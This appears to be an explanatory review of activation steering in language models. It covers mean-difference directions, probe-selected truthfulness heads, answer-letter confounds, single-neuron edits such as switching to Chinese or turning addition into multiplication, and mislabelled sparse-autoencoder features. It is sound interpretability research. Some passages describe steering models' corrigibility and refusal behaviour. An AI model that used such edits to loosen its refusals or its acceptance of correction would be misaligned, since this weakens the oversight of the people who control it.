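# Do single-neuron and attention-head interventions generalise across prompts and model sizes?

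## How neurons, attention heads and directions are used for steering

Activation steering changes a language model's output by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers have used such edits to push models towards truthful answers, safer code, a formal tone or another language. They find each edit using a particular set of prompts and a particular model. Whether the edit still works on differently worded prompts, or the same method works in a model a hundred times larger, depends a good deal on which part of the network they edited and how they chose it.

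### The parts of the network

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector as a running sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. This sum is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, a matrix turns it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

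The layers alternate between attention layers and feed-forward blocks (also called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs). A feed-forward block multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to them, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original width. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. Its activation is a single number, which scales a fixed vector that the block adds to the stream. A block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a 32-layer model with a stream of 4,096 dimensions would have about half a million neurons.

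Attention heads copy information from one token position to another, and there are far fewer of them than neurons. Each head computes a value vector at every position it can attend to, takes a weighted sum of those vectors, and multiplies the sum by its own output matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer add independent terms to the stream, so researchers can edit one head without changing the others in that layer. "Head output" can mean the vector before or after multiplication by the output matrix. Steering papers mostly edit the vector before this multiplication, when it is short, often 64 or 128 numbers.

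A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few vectors from a much larger learned set. Each vector is a feature, and researchers can also steer the model by turning a feature up or down.

### From contrast pairs to a direction

Steering a whole layer or an attention head requires a direction in which to shift its activations. This direction is usually computed from contrast pairs, each made of two otherwise similar inputs, only one of which shows the target behaviour. One pair is enough to compute a direction. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) gives the example of subtracting the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love". The result is noisy, though, because the two words differ in more than sentiment.

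Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used hundreds of pairs. Their method starts from a question with two possible answers, (A) and (B), one of which shows the behaviour. They append the letter of that answer to make the positive prompt and the other letter to make the negative one. They run the model on both, record the residual stream at one layer at the position of the letter, and subtract. Averaging over all N pairs gives the mean-difference direction:

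v = (1/N) · Σ [a(positive) − a(negative)]

While the model writes its answer, they add a multiple of v to the residual stream at every position after the user's prompt. A positive multiple should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one weaken it. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, a multiplier of +1 raised the average probability of the "corrigible" answer (accepting changes to oneself) from 0.57 to 0.83, and −1 lowered it to 0.45. Sycophancy hardly changed. These scores come from 50 new questions in the same format as the old ones, so they are weak evidence about how steering works with new wording.

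Averaging removes random variation between pairs, but not a difference that always coincides with the label. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by answer letter, whatever the behaviour, but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way up the layers. If the answer showing the behaviour had always been A, the average would have substantially reflected the letter as well. Averaging also assumes that one direction is enough, so some researchers instead cluster the activation differences and keep several directions.

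### The edit at a single head

At the level of one attention head, the standard edit is

a′ = a + α · σ · v

Here a is the head's activation at the current token, before the output matrix is applied, and a′ is the activation that replaces it. The steering direction v is a unit vector with the same dimension as a. σ is the standard deviation, across the fitting prompts, of the head's activation projected onto v. All the edited heads share the same strength α, which is a single number. For a single neuron, a is a number and v is +1 or −1.

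The formula includes σ because activations vary more in some heads than in others. Setting α = 5 moves each head by five of its own standard deviations along v, which is 1.5 for a head with a standard deviation of 0.3 and 10 for a head with a standard deviation of 2. The formula comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which used it to steer towards truthfulness at heads chosen with a probe. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses the same formula for mathematics, with v pointing from the mean activation on problems the model got wrong to the mean on those it got right. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) instead divides an unscaled mean difference by σ, so an α of 5 there does not produce the same size of shift as in *COMPASS*.

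Under this formula, the edit adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt, after multiplication by the head's output matrix. If steering works in one prompt style but fails in another, the difference must therefore come from what the stream already contained or how later layers processed the added vector.

### Four ways to choose where to edit

The simplest selection rule, taking the component with the largest activation on text that shows the target, can pick components that steer poorly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows this for sparse autoencoder features in Google's Gemma 2 models. One feature was active on the word "primary" but had almost no effect on the next token. Turning it up did nothing useful at low and medium strength, and at high strength the model wrote "school" repeatedly, as though the last word had been "primary". Another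 feature did not match its input tokens at all, but it strongly raised the probability of "hair", and at the right strength the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Discarding features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times better.

A more careful rule is to choose the components whose activations differ most across contrast pairs, which at least excludes those that are always active. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested this and similar statistical rankings by keeping the top 50 features and filling the other 50 places at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random mixtures steered better than the official top 100. This is only limited evidence against the rankings, because a few of 32 draws should win by luck and every mixture kept the best-ranked half. The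 result for attention heads is more worrying. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), heads chosen by how far their activations separated showed no consistent advantage over random heads, on 512 test problems per setting.

Researchers also use probe accuracy to choose which heads to edit. A probe is a simple classifier trained on one head's activations to predict a label, such as "true" or "false". Researchers edit the heads whose probes do best on held-out examples. But probes can often read the same property from many heads. *LocUS* (2026) reports high probe accuracy spread broadly over heads and layers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 1,024 heads, Yan and Yao found 960 heads whose probes could tell safe code from code with faulty certificate checks at least 65% of the time, which does little to narrow the search. The ranking can also change with the scoring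 method. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the linear probe with a nonlinear encoder and scored heads by how well they separated good answers from bad. Its top 48 heads had minimal overlap with the linear probe's top 48.

The remaining criterion is causal effect, meaning how much the output changes when the component is changed. In activation patching, one runs the model on one member of a contrast pair, swaps in the component's activation from the other member, and measures the change in some score. In ablation, one sets the activation to zero or to an average. Yan and Yao ablated heads one at a time and compared the resulting ranking with the probe's. Across five kinds of security flaw, the rank correlation never exceeded 0.072 in absolute value, and the head with the largest causal effect ranked between 65th and 250th in the probe's list. They tested only the probe's top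 256 heads, which by itself lowers the correlation, so the figure over all 1,024 could be higher. But the steering results point the same way, as edits at probe-ranked heads trailed edits at causally ranked heads by 14.6% in average reduction of vulnerable code. In *COMPASS*, steering at probe-ranked heads lowered the same Llama model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 40.8% to 23.6%.

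So causal effect looks like the best of the four. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), which studies models given conflicting instructions, also supports this. There, steering a random half of the heads made the output collapse about 17 times as often as steering heads chosen for their direct effect on the logits. But a causal effect is always measured on a particular score, and that score can depend on the prompt style. Dutta and colleagues rank heads by how far each pushes the first generated token towards tokens that tend to open correct answers. In the case they illustrate, that token is "To", as in "To find the total", while wrong answers tend to open with a dollar sign. Their choice of heads therefore depends partly on how answers to one brief prompt begin.

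### Two neurons, worked through

An example with invented numbers shows how the criteria differ. Suppose we want to raise a target score, such as the logit of the truthful answer minus the logit of the false one, and we have two candidate neurons.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on positive and negative prompt | 5.0 and 1.0 | 1.0 and 0.2 |
| Activation difference | 4.0 | 0.8 |
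| Change in score per unit of activation | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Difference × change per unit | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| Activation difference in a second prompt style | 0 | 0.7 |
| Difference × change per unit, second style | 0 | 0.63 |

Neuron A has the larger activation and the larger difference, so both of the simpler rules select it. But its difference of 4.0 changes the score by only 0.20, while neuron B's much smaller difference changes it by 0.72. Neuron A could still be used for steering in principle, but changing the score by 0.72 would require shifting its activation by 14.4 units, more than three times the difference it shows between paired prompts.

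The second prompt style shows that A was tracking layout. In the first style, the positive and negative prompts also differed in layout, perhaps by a line break before the answer. The second style removes that difference, and A's activation difference falls to zero while B's is still 0.7. A probe trained on the first style could also have relied on A, because the layout predicted the label there.

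Researchers also compute the product in the table when activation patching, which needs a separate run for every component, is too slow. This method, attribution patching, multiplies each component's activation difference by the gradient of the score (its rate of change per unit of activation), and estimates the effect of every component from one backward pass (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*). It assumes that the effect is linear. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to nonlinear responses later in the network, which can't be seen by examining the component alone. The error can be very uneven across components. In one GPT-2 test in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of it.

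The example also ignores compensation by later layers. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases in which ablating one attention layer causes another to compensate for part of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation for single heads in Pythia-1B, a small open research model, over a million tokens of text, and found that later components compensated for many heads, though imperfectly. Neuron B's 0.72 might therefore be much smaller in a real network. An ablation test can also miss an important component because later components compensate for its removal.

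### Three questions inside "generalise"

When a paper reports that an edit generalises, it may mean that the same component matters in a new setting, that the same direction works there, or that the same strength works there, and one of these can be true when another is not.

Neuron B carries over, but neuron A does not. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports a real test of this kind on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. Ablating heads selected on symbolic yes/no prompts reduced accuracy on a task in ordinary language more than ablating the same number of random heads in the same layers. How far the heads carried over depended on the order of the material, how the answer was read out and what replaced the ablated activation.

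The same set of heads cannot be tested across two models, because head 18 of layer 14 in one does not correspond to head 18 of layer 14 in the other. Yan and Yao repeated their study on Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers of 28 heads, while the Llama model has 32 layers of 32. They sampled 2,500 new contrast pairs from Qwen itself. The procedure carried over to Qwen. This result is useful, but it does not show that a fixed set of heads works on new prompts.

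A component may matter in both settings and still need a different direction in each. For a neuron, only the sign can differ, but a head with 128 dimensions could carry the same information along one direction for multiple-choice questions and another for free text. Dutta and colleagues applied their edit to two unseen sets of mathematics problems without re-fitting anything, and it still helped. This kind of test checks the component, direction and strength together, so success is evidence that all three transfer, but a failure would not show which of them did not.

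Strength is the easiest of the three to overlook. Every edit has a steering window, the range of strengths α in which the behaviour changes and the text stays coherent. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, tried strengths from −1 to 4 in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Constant steering towards Italian produced a coherent sentence about deserts at strength 1, but Italian words in no sensible order at strength 4. For formality, even slight steering at every step made the output markedly less fluent. Measuring strength in standard deviations (σ) helps to compare heads, but σ is calculated from the fitting prompts, and both the spread of activations and the steering window may differ on prompts of another style. An edit that fails on new prompts at its old α may only need a different one, and a test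 at a single strength cannot show whether the strength, the direction or the head is wrong.

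## Truthfulness heads chosen by a probe

Most work on steering individual attention heads builds on inference-time intervention, which Li and colleagues published in June 2023. Their main model was LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released that year, so their results are now dated. The method is still worth explaining because later papers keep using it as a baseline and because it chooses heads by probe accuracy.

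### Inference-time intervention

Li and colleagues started with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, written to draw out common misconceptions. They joined each question to several true and false answers, which gave 5,918 labelled pairs, and recorded every head's activation at the last token of each pair. They then trained one linear probe per head on four-fifths of the pairs and ranked the heads by their probes' accuracy on the rest.

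Probes on many of the model's 1,024 heads did no better than chance. The best, on head 18 of layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy. This score is slightly inflated because it is the highest of 1,024 on the same data used to rank the heads. A single probe trained on the outputs of all the heads together reached only 84.4%, so a linear probe could find little more in all the heads than in the best one.

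They then shifted the top K heads at every generated token, using the formula given earlier, with v pointing from the mean activation on false answers to the mean on true ones. They chose K = 48 and α = 15 after a sweep on 10% of the questions. Stronger edits made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but uninformative, so their main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness.

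When 5% of the questions were used for fitting, this score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, and the share of truthful answers rose from 31.6% to 49.1%. Putting sample questions and answers in the prompt instead gave a score of 49.5%, and adding the edit raised it to 51.4%. The edit raised the score more in two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% in Vicuna. Multiple-choice accuracy in LLaMA-7B rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%.

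The printed answers show what counted as an improvement. One question was what happens if you step on cracks in the pavement. The unedited model's answer was that you will break your mother's back. The edited model's answer was that you may break your leg, which the scorer marked as true. The scorer also accepted "The answer is not known" where the unedited model had given a wrong surname. Still, informativeness fell only from 96.7% to 93.3% in that run while truthfulness rose from 31.6% to 54.5%, so outright refusals cannot explain most of the gain.

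Li and colleagues also tried the edit on three other datasets without re-fitting anything. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU (exam-style questions in 57 subjects). They suggest that the edit helped on MMLU because its questions resemble TruthfulQA's in format, though Natural Questions gained slightly more. The same combination of heads, directions and strength therefore gave modest gains on new questions. All three tests ranked ready-made answers by probability, so they don't show whether the model would write more truthful text on those questions. The edit also worked with a different prompt. Li and colleagues fitted it on bare question-answer pairs, but generated answers after a preamble with instructions and six sample questions.

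Random directions at the selected heads barely changed the score (31.2%, against 30.5% unedited), and editing every head scored 35.4%, against 42.3% for editing only the selected ones. Neither comparison included 48 heads drawn at random, which would be needed to credit the probe's ranking of heads. The probe's own weight vector was a poor steering direction, scoring 34.8%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the direction most correlated with truth might not be causal.

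### Directions that follow the answer letter

A probe can also be accurate for a reason unrelated to the concept. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this by fixing a steering direction and then changing the answer encoding, which is how the prompt writes the answer options. Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. For example, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. The prompt lists A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected, and the model must answer with a letter.

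To steer from "taboo" to "expected", they averaged activation differences over pairs that shared a setting and a behaviour, at the last token before the answer. Then they changed what the answer letters meant. If A now means "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", for example, a direction that encodes the concept should raise A relative to B, while a direction that encodes the letters should still raise C relative to A. Under the original lettering, both directions should raise C relative to A, so no test in that format can separate them.

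Any large change to the activations might shift the letter probabilities by an amount that depends on the lettering. To control for this, Gao and colleagues measured the average effect of five random vectors of the same length as the steering direction under each lettering, and subtracted it.

They first steered the residual stream in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. Under the original lettering, the steering moved the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the other by 4.63. Under the five other letterings, the shift towards the old letters was between 3.00 and 4.13, while the shift towards the concept ranged from −0.97 to 2.18.

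For the head-level replication, Gao and colleagues followed Li and colleagues' method. They took heads from layers at 50%, 62.5%, 75% and 87.5% of each model's depth and trained a ridge probe (a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights) on each head to tell the two labels in a contrast apart. They then ranked the heads by validation accuracy and steered along their mean differences. They chose the number of heads (8 to 48) and the strength (5 to 20) by the gain on validation pairs under the original lettering. They had decided beforehand to keep only models where that gain was positive, which left Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The results below are averages over these three models after subtracting the random-direction effect.

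| Meaning of A / B / C | Shift towards the concept | Shift towards the original letters |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 7.54 | 7.54 |
| expected / taboo / normal | −2.19 | 6.26 |
| normal / expected / taboo | −3.05 | 6.28 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 0.14 | 6.27 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 1.71 | 7.34 |
| expected / normal / taboo | −0.56 | 6.35 |

Steering affects the letters in almost the same way whatever they mean. Under three of the five new letterings, steering towards a label made it less likely relative to the label it was supposed to replace. The tuning could not have prevented this because it used the original lettering, under which an edit that changes the preference for particular letters scores as well as one that changes the concept.

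Averaging probably doesn't remove the letters because they correlate with the labels: just before answering, the model tends to lean towards C in the expected scenarios and A in the taboo ones. When Gao and colleagues instead recorded residual-stream activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appear, the letter effect fell by 98%. But the effect on the concept was also close to zero, so this did not fix the steering. They also isolated the part of the original direction that most affects the letter logits. It made up 15.4% of the direction's squared length but accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect.

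Changing only the option labels, from A/B/C to X/Y/Z or 1/2/3, weakened the edit's effect in every model. In Gemma, the effect dropped from 3.36 to 0.28 with X/Y/Z and 0.42 with 1/2/3.

The pattern has exceptions. On average over all the symbols and row orders, Qwen followed the concept more than the letters, and it did so again on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. On a third dataset, of actions labelled bad, ok or good, the average over the four models favoured the concept under every new lettering. But three of the four models were steered at earlier layers on this dataset, and on NormBank the letters dominated only in later layers, so the choice of layer may explain some of the reversal.

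Gao and colleagues partly correct this by averaging directions extracted under all six letterings, so that the letters largely cancel. In the residual stream, this reduced letter-following in all four models. The gain under the original lettering fell from 4.62 to 1.26, which suggests that most of it had come from the letters. The gain when the model had to write the label itself rose from 2.85 to 3.91. They did not try the averaging on heads.

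This confound cannot explain the 2023 result, because Li and colleagues fitted their directions on full-text answers without letters. A similar confound might explain it, since true answers in TruthfulQA often deny a premise ("Nothing in particular happens"), and shifting the model towards denial would raise its score there. That shift would help less on TriviaQA, where the gain was only 1.5 points.

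A model's written answers can also disagree with its multiple-choice scores. When Gao and colleagues reran Panickssery and colleagues' published refusal direction on two Llama 2 models, it strongly shifted the models towards the refusing option in A/B questions, but three AI judges found no increase in refusal in the models' open-ended answers.

### Why a readable signal may not steer

Llama 3.1 was excluded from the head-level test because the selected intervention produced no positive gain, even under the original lettering. Its probes did work, with the best head reaching 0.785 validation accuracy, where guessing would give 0.5. The selected intervention used eight heads at strength 5, the smallest values in the search, so none of the stronger settings did better.

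Fitting a probe to activations takes no account of how later layers use them. Those layers respond strongly to some directions in the residual stream and barely to others. If the head's signal lies along a direction they barely respond to, a probe can still read the signal, but changing it will not change the answer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such signals epiphenomenal. The model may also hold several copies of the same information and use only one of them.

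Or the probe may be detecting something that predicts the label but does not produce it. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* studied a 3-million-parameter model trained from scratch on arithmetic puzzles. By the end of a solution, a probe could rank a correct attempt above an incorrect one about 94% of the time. But no direction the researchers tested consistently improved the model's reasoning, even when they optimised vectors directly to make correct final answers more likely. The probe may have been partly detecting how easy the puzzle was, and adding an "easy puzzle" signal to a hard puzzle would not make the model do the arithmetic correctly.

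Even when the right information is present, the probe's weights can point the wrong way. If true and false answers have the same spread of activations, the best linear probe points along

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations on true and false answers and Σ is the covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ favours directions in which the activations vary little. Take a head with two independent coordinates. In the first, the means differ by 2.0 and the standard deviation is 2.0. In the second, the means differ by 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The probe's weights are 2.0/4 = 0.5 and 0.2/0.01 = 20, so it relies almost entirely on the second coordinate, which separates the classes more cleanly. The mean difference points almost entirely along the first.

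The steering formula makes this worse, because it multiplies the shift by the standard deviation along the chosen direction. This standard deviation is about 2.0 for the mean difference but only about 0.11 for the probe's direction, so at the same α the shift along the probe's direction is roughly one-eighteenth as large. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that the probe direction, at its best strength, changed the model's next-token probabilities much less than the mean difference did.

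The gap also appears in a much larger model. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) compared directions at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B for reducing tool use. A probe separated the two kinds of heading perfectly on validation data, but steering along its direction left an average tool-use score of 1.235, against 0.235 for the mean difference. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) shows that restricting the probe to directions with a large effect on later computation can fix part of the problem. Median accuracy dropped from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved substantially, often to about the level of the mean difference.

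Probe confidence also does not predict which prompts steering will work on. For one kind of medical error, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found a correlation of −0.002 between the probe's confidence on a case and the effect of steering on it. About 88% of the contrast signal overlapped with computation the model needed for the task, and erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

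A failed edit does not prove that the model ignores the signal, though. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a truth probe with perfect accuracy, but steering along the probe's direction had no effect at low strengths. In one version of the experiment, the model gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any of the strengths tested. It also gave none without steering, so the test could have detected only an increase. Stronger steering, or an edit other than a fixed shift, might still have worked.

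Instead of training a probe, one can check how closely a layer's representation aligns with the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that this alignment strongly predicts where steering works. But selecting layers this way could make the letter problem worse. Gao and colleagues built a direction using only the gradients of the letter logits and no concept, and its letter effect was almost twice that of the ordinary steering direction. Ranking heads by their causal effect, which a later section covers, also needs to be checked with changed answer options.

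### Better head selection

Zhan and colleagues blame the linear probe, so their method, REAL, keeps the mean-difference directions but chooses the heads differently. For each head, a small autoencoder compresses the activation into eight segments and replaces each with the nearest of 32 learned vectors, turning the activation into a sequence of eight codes. Training moves examples with the same label closer together and examples with different labels further apart. Two small sequence models then learn which codes are typical of truthful and untruthful answers, and the head's score is how well the ratio of the two models' likelihoods separates new truthful examples from untruthful ones. REAL steers the 48 highest-scoring heads, and steers more strongly the higher a head's score.

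The table gives the percentage of TruthfulQA questions on which the correct answer ranked first.

| Model | Unsteered | Heads from linear probes | Heads from REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 25.46 | 27.42 | 34.27 |
| Llama2-7B | 26.89 | 32.90 | 39.29 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 28.52 | 32.80 | 36.97 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 35.38 | 35.01 | 38.68 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.56 | 36.71 | 42.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.53 | 30.72 | 45.59 |
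| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.21 | 24.48 | 44.43 |

Steering at the heads chosen by the probe made four of the seven models worse than no steering, while REAL improved all seven. A separate 2026 re-test, discussed later with clustered directions, found that head steering improved four of six models. REAL's headline gain of 81.5% is for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and is measured against the probe-based edit, which had badly damaged that model. The relative gain over the unsteered model is 10.5%.

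Zhan and colleagues suspect that the older method fails on Qwen and Llama 3.1 because of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. That can't fully explain the failure, since Gao and colleagues strongly shifted the same Qwen model's letter preferences using probe-selected heads.

An ablation on Llama2-7B-Chat helps clarify the benefit of better head selection. With 48 heads in each set and the same strength for every head, the probe's heads and REAL's performed almost identically at strength 10, scoring 35.15% and 35.27%. At strength 20, the probe's heads fell to 26.09% while REAL's rose to 38.14%, and weighting the heads by their scores brought REAL to 42.84%. So in this model, the main advantage of REAL's heads was that they allowed a stronger intervention without a loss in performance. A comparison at only one strength could have found either almost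 no difference or a 12-point gap.

The gains also appeared in written answers, as judged by another language model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered truthfully 76.1% of the time without steering, 57.5% when steered using the probe's heads and 80.6% when steered using REAL's.

Zhan and colleagues tested whether the heads chosen on TruthfulQA transfer to two other benchmarks without further tuning. On MQuAKE, which asks questions that require several facts, exact-match accuracy rose from 20.95% to 30.40% with the probe's heads and to 36.40% with REAL's. On CLUTRR, which tests reasoning about relationships described in a text, it rose from 38.00% to 47.00% with the probe's heads and to 51.33% with REAL's. This is good evidence that the selected heads matter beyond TruthfulQA, but it comes only from Llama2-7B-Chat, a model in which the older method already worked. They did not run this test on the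 newer models, where probe selection had failed.

REAL's scores also varied widely between models, with no consistent pattern in where the best heads lay, so each new model needs its own search. REAL still scores a head by how well its activations separate the labels, not by the head's effect on the output. If an answer letter always coincided with the label, a more flexible probe could pick up the letter just as easily as a linear one could, and Zhan and colleagues did not test their heads with the options relabelled.

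## Single neurons and small sets of neurons

A neuron writes to the residual stream in only one direction, so an edit to it can vary only in sign and strength. Even so, Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, found that editing one neuron makes a model answer in Chinese and editing another makes a model multiply when asked to add. Liu also tried to predict when such an edit will switch a behaviour and when it will only wreck the text.

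### Strength relative to the residual stream

Call the residual stream at the edited layer r, and the vector that the neuron adds to it v. The edit replaces r with r + t·v. The same t can be trivial for one neuron and overwhelming for another, because the lengths of r and v vary across layers and models. Liu therefore measures strength against a budget B:

B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖, and g = t / B

The bars denote length, so at g = 1 the edit adds a vector as long as the stream. If the stream has length 100 and v has length 2, the budget is 50, and t = 17 gives a strength g of 0.34.

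Later layers normalise the stream before using it, which removes its length but keeps its direction. What matters is how far the edit turns the stream towards v. For most neurons v starts almost at right angles to the stream, so the cosine of the angle between v and the edited stream is

cos θ = g / √(1 + g²)

This is 0 with no edit and 0.71 at g = 1, and it approaches 1 as the edit gets stronger. Liu's measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places.

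The behaviour switches at one cosine value, called the trigger, and the text collapses into repetition or nonsense at another, called the ceiling. The steering window lies between them, and if the ceiling is reached before the trigger, no steering strength works. Liu concedes that this is close to a definition. The theory is useful only if it predicts both values before anyone runs the edit.

Liu's method predicts the ceiling, the g at which text breaks up, better than it predicts the trigger. In seven of eight models, random neurons broke up the text at an average g between 1.37 and 1.79, so measuring the stream once gives a fair estimate of the ceiling. For fifteen further neurons, all connected with refusal, the predicted ceiling was off by 0.14 on average. For the trigger, Liu gives only typical values, about 0.3 for switching language or arithmetic operator and about 0.45 for refusal.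 Liu's forecasts of whether a neuron would steer were right for 11 of the fifteen, one more than if the forecast had always been "yes".

The eighth model, Gemma-3-4B, collapsed at a g of only 0.31. Nearly all the length of its residual stream lies along one dimension, which Liu thinks is why a small push in another direction overwhelms the rest. Gemma also normalises each feed-forward block's output before adding it to the stream, so none of the four neurons that Liu pushed to extreme activations could raise the cosine above 0.19. A procedure that carries over from Qwen to Llama can fail in another model of similar size.

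The effect of editing neurons also depends on training. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) edited similar neurons in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The edits changed behaviour only in the instruction-tuned versions; in the base models, they shifted only the content of the text. Liu tested no model above 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether these steering windows persist in much larger models, where steering directions can lose their windows.

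### The language neuron and the arithmetic neuron

Editing neuron 347 of layer 25 in Qwen3-4B switches the model's answers from English to Chinese. The trigger is 0.32 and the ceiling is 0.84, or about 0.34 and 1.55 in units of g. Between these values, the edit worked on all 12 test prompts, usually from the first generated token. For example, the edited model answers "What is a computer?" sensibly in Chinese. Near the ceiling, it still writes in Chinese but gets stuck in loops, so a test that only detects Chinese would count broken text as a success.

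In Llama-3.1-8B, neuron 13312 of layer 19 turns addition into multiplication. Given "3+4=", the edited model writes "3 × 4 = 12". The effect starts at a strength between 0.3 and 0.4, and the ceiling is again 0.84. Liu scored the answers by exact match, so garbled text got no credit. The product did not appear within the first six generated tokens at any of 13 strengths, so a search that looked only at the next token would have missed this neuron. At strengths between the starting point and the ceiling, the product typically appeared by the eighth token. Liu found a neuron with the same effect in Qwen3.5-2B, which belongs to a different model family, but each model needed its own search.

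Liu then wrote prompts that worked against the edit. Editing the language neuron produced Chinese on every prompt, even when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. Editing the arithmetic neuron made the model multiply even after worked examples of addition. For each neuron, Liu also tried seven random neurons with a similar budget, and none of them switched the behaviour under any wording. The arithmetic neuron's score fell after worked examples of multiplication, but the model still multiplied in all 12 answers. The score fell only because the model added explanations and copied the examples, which the scorer rejected. This is better evidence of robustness to wording than there is for the probe-selected heads, although it covers only three kinds of prompt for each neuron.

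Other behaviours had no such switch. Liu looked for a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that would turn a prose answer into JSON, a structured data format. Liu scanned 1,200 neurons and found none, then ranked 57,344 neurons by how much they raised the score of an opening bracket and generated text using the highest-ranked ones. Some made the model open a bracket, but none produced valid JSON on most prompts.

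Liu searched for a neuron that reverses the order of a sorted list. The best candidate reversed two of 12 lists, but both began with their largest number, and many unrelated neurons reversed them too. In a follow-up, even a randomly chosen neuron reversed some lists that began with their largest number. No neuron reversed a list without that cue, and disturbing the neurons was only amplifying it. Liu could see this only by checking which prompts had changed, because the average rate alone would have looked like a weak effect of the candidate neuron.

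Liu found the two working neurons by comparing average activations on contrasting prompts to get candidates, then editing each candidate at a range of strengths. Ranking by gradient would have missed both, because the arithmetic neuron came last in a pool of 61 and the language neuron was in the bottom few per cent of its own ranking. The earlier two-neuron example assumed that each unit of activation has the same effect, but the arithmetic neuron has almost no effect per unit at small strengths. Liu's explanation is that the neuron pushes the stream in a direction that does not itself favour either answer, and later layers turn a large enough push into a preference for one answer. A large activation difference does not guarantee that a neuron can be used for steering either, since in one screen of 301,056 neurons, the neuron with the largest difference had no usable steering window.

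### When a feature's label misdescribes its effect

Researchers usually label a sparse autoencoder feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, then steer with it at one typical strength to check the label. Arad and colleagues had already shown that some features with clear labels barely affect the output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) describe a feature that affects the output, but not in the way its label suggests.

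The feature comes from Qwen3-1.7B. It was most active on answers that opened with phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". They then asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as "Are you sentient?", at five steering strengths, and sampled 12 answers to each question at each strength. They repeated the sweep on eight introspective prompts that they had not used to find the feature. The table gives the share of answers containing a disclaimer.

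| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity questions | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Eight unseen prompts | 0% | 8% | 23% | 2% | 0% |

Turning the feature either up or down made disclaimers rarer. If the feature caused disclaimers, turning it up should have produced more of them. At +500 the model often wrote like a meditative philosopher ("I am deep in contemplation and introspection"), and at +1000 it repeated itself in the same voice. The feature's label described the texts on which it normally fires, but not the effect of turning it up.

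The same pattern appears on the unseen prompts, including the philosophical voice at +500, so the mismatch is not limited to questions about identity. But these prompts are a weaker test, because the unsteered model gave a disclaimer only 23% of the time, which left less room for the rate to fall.

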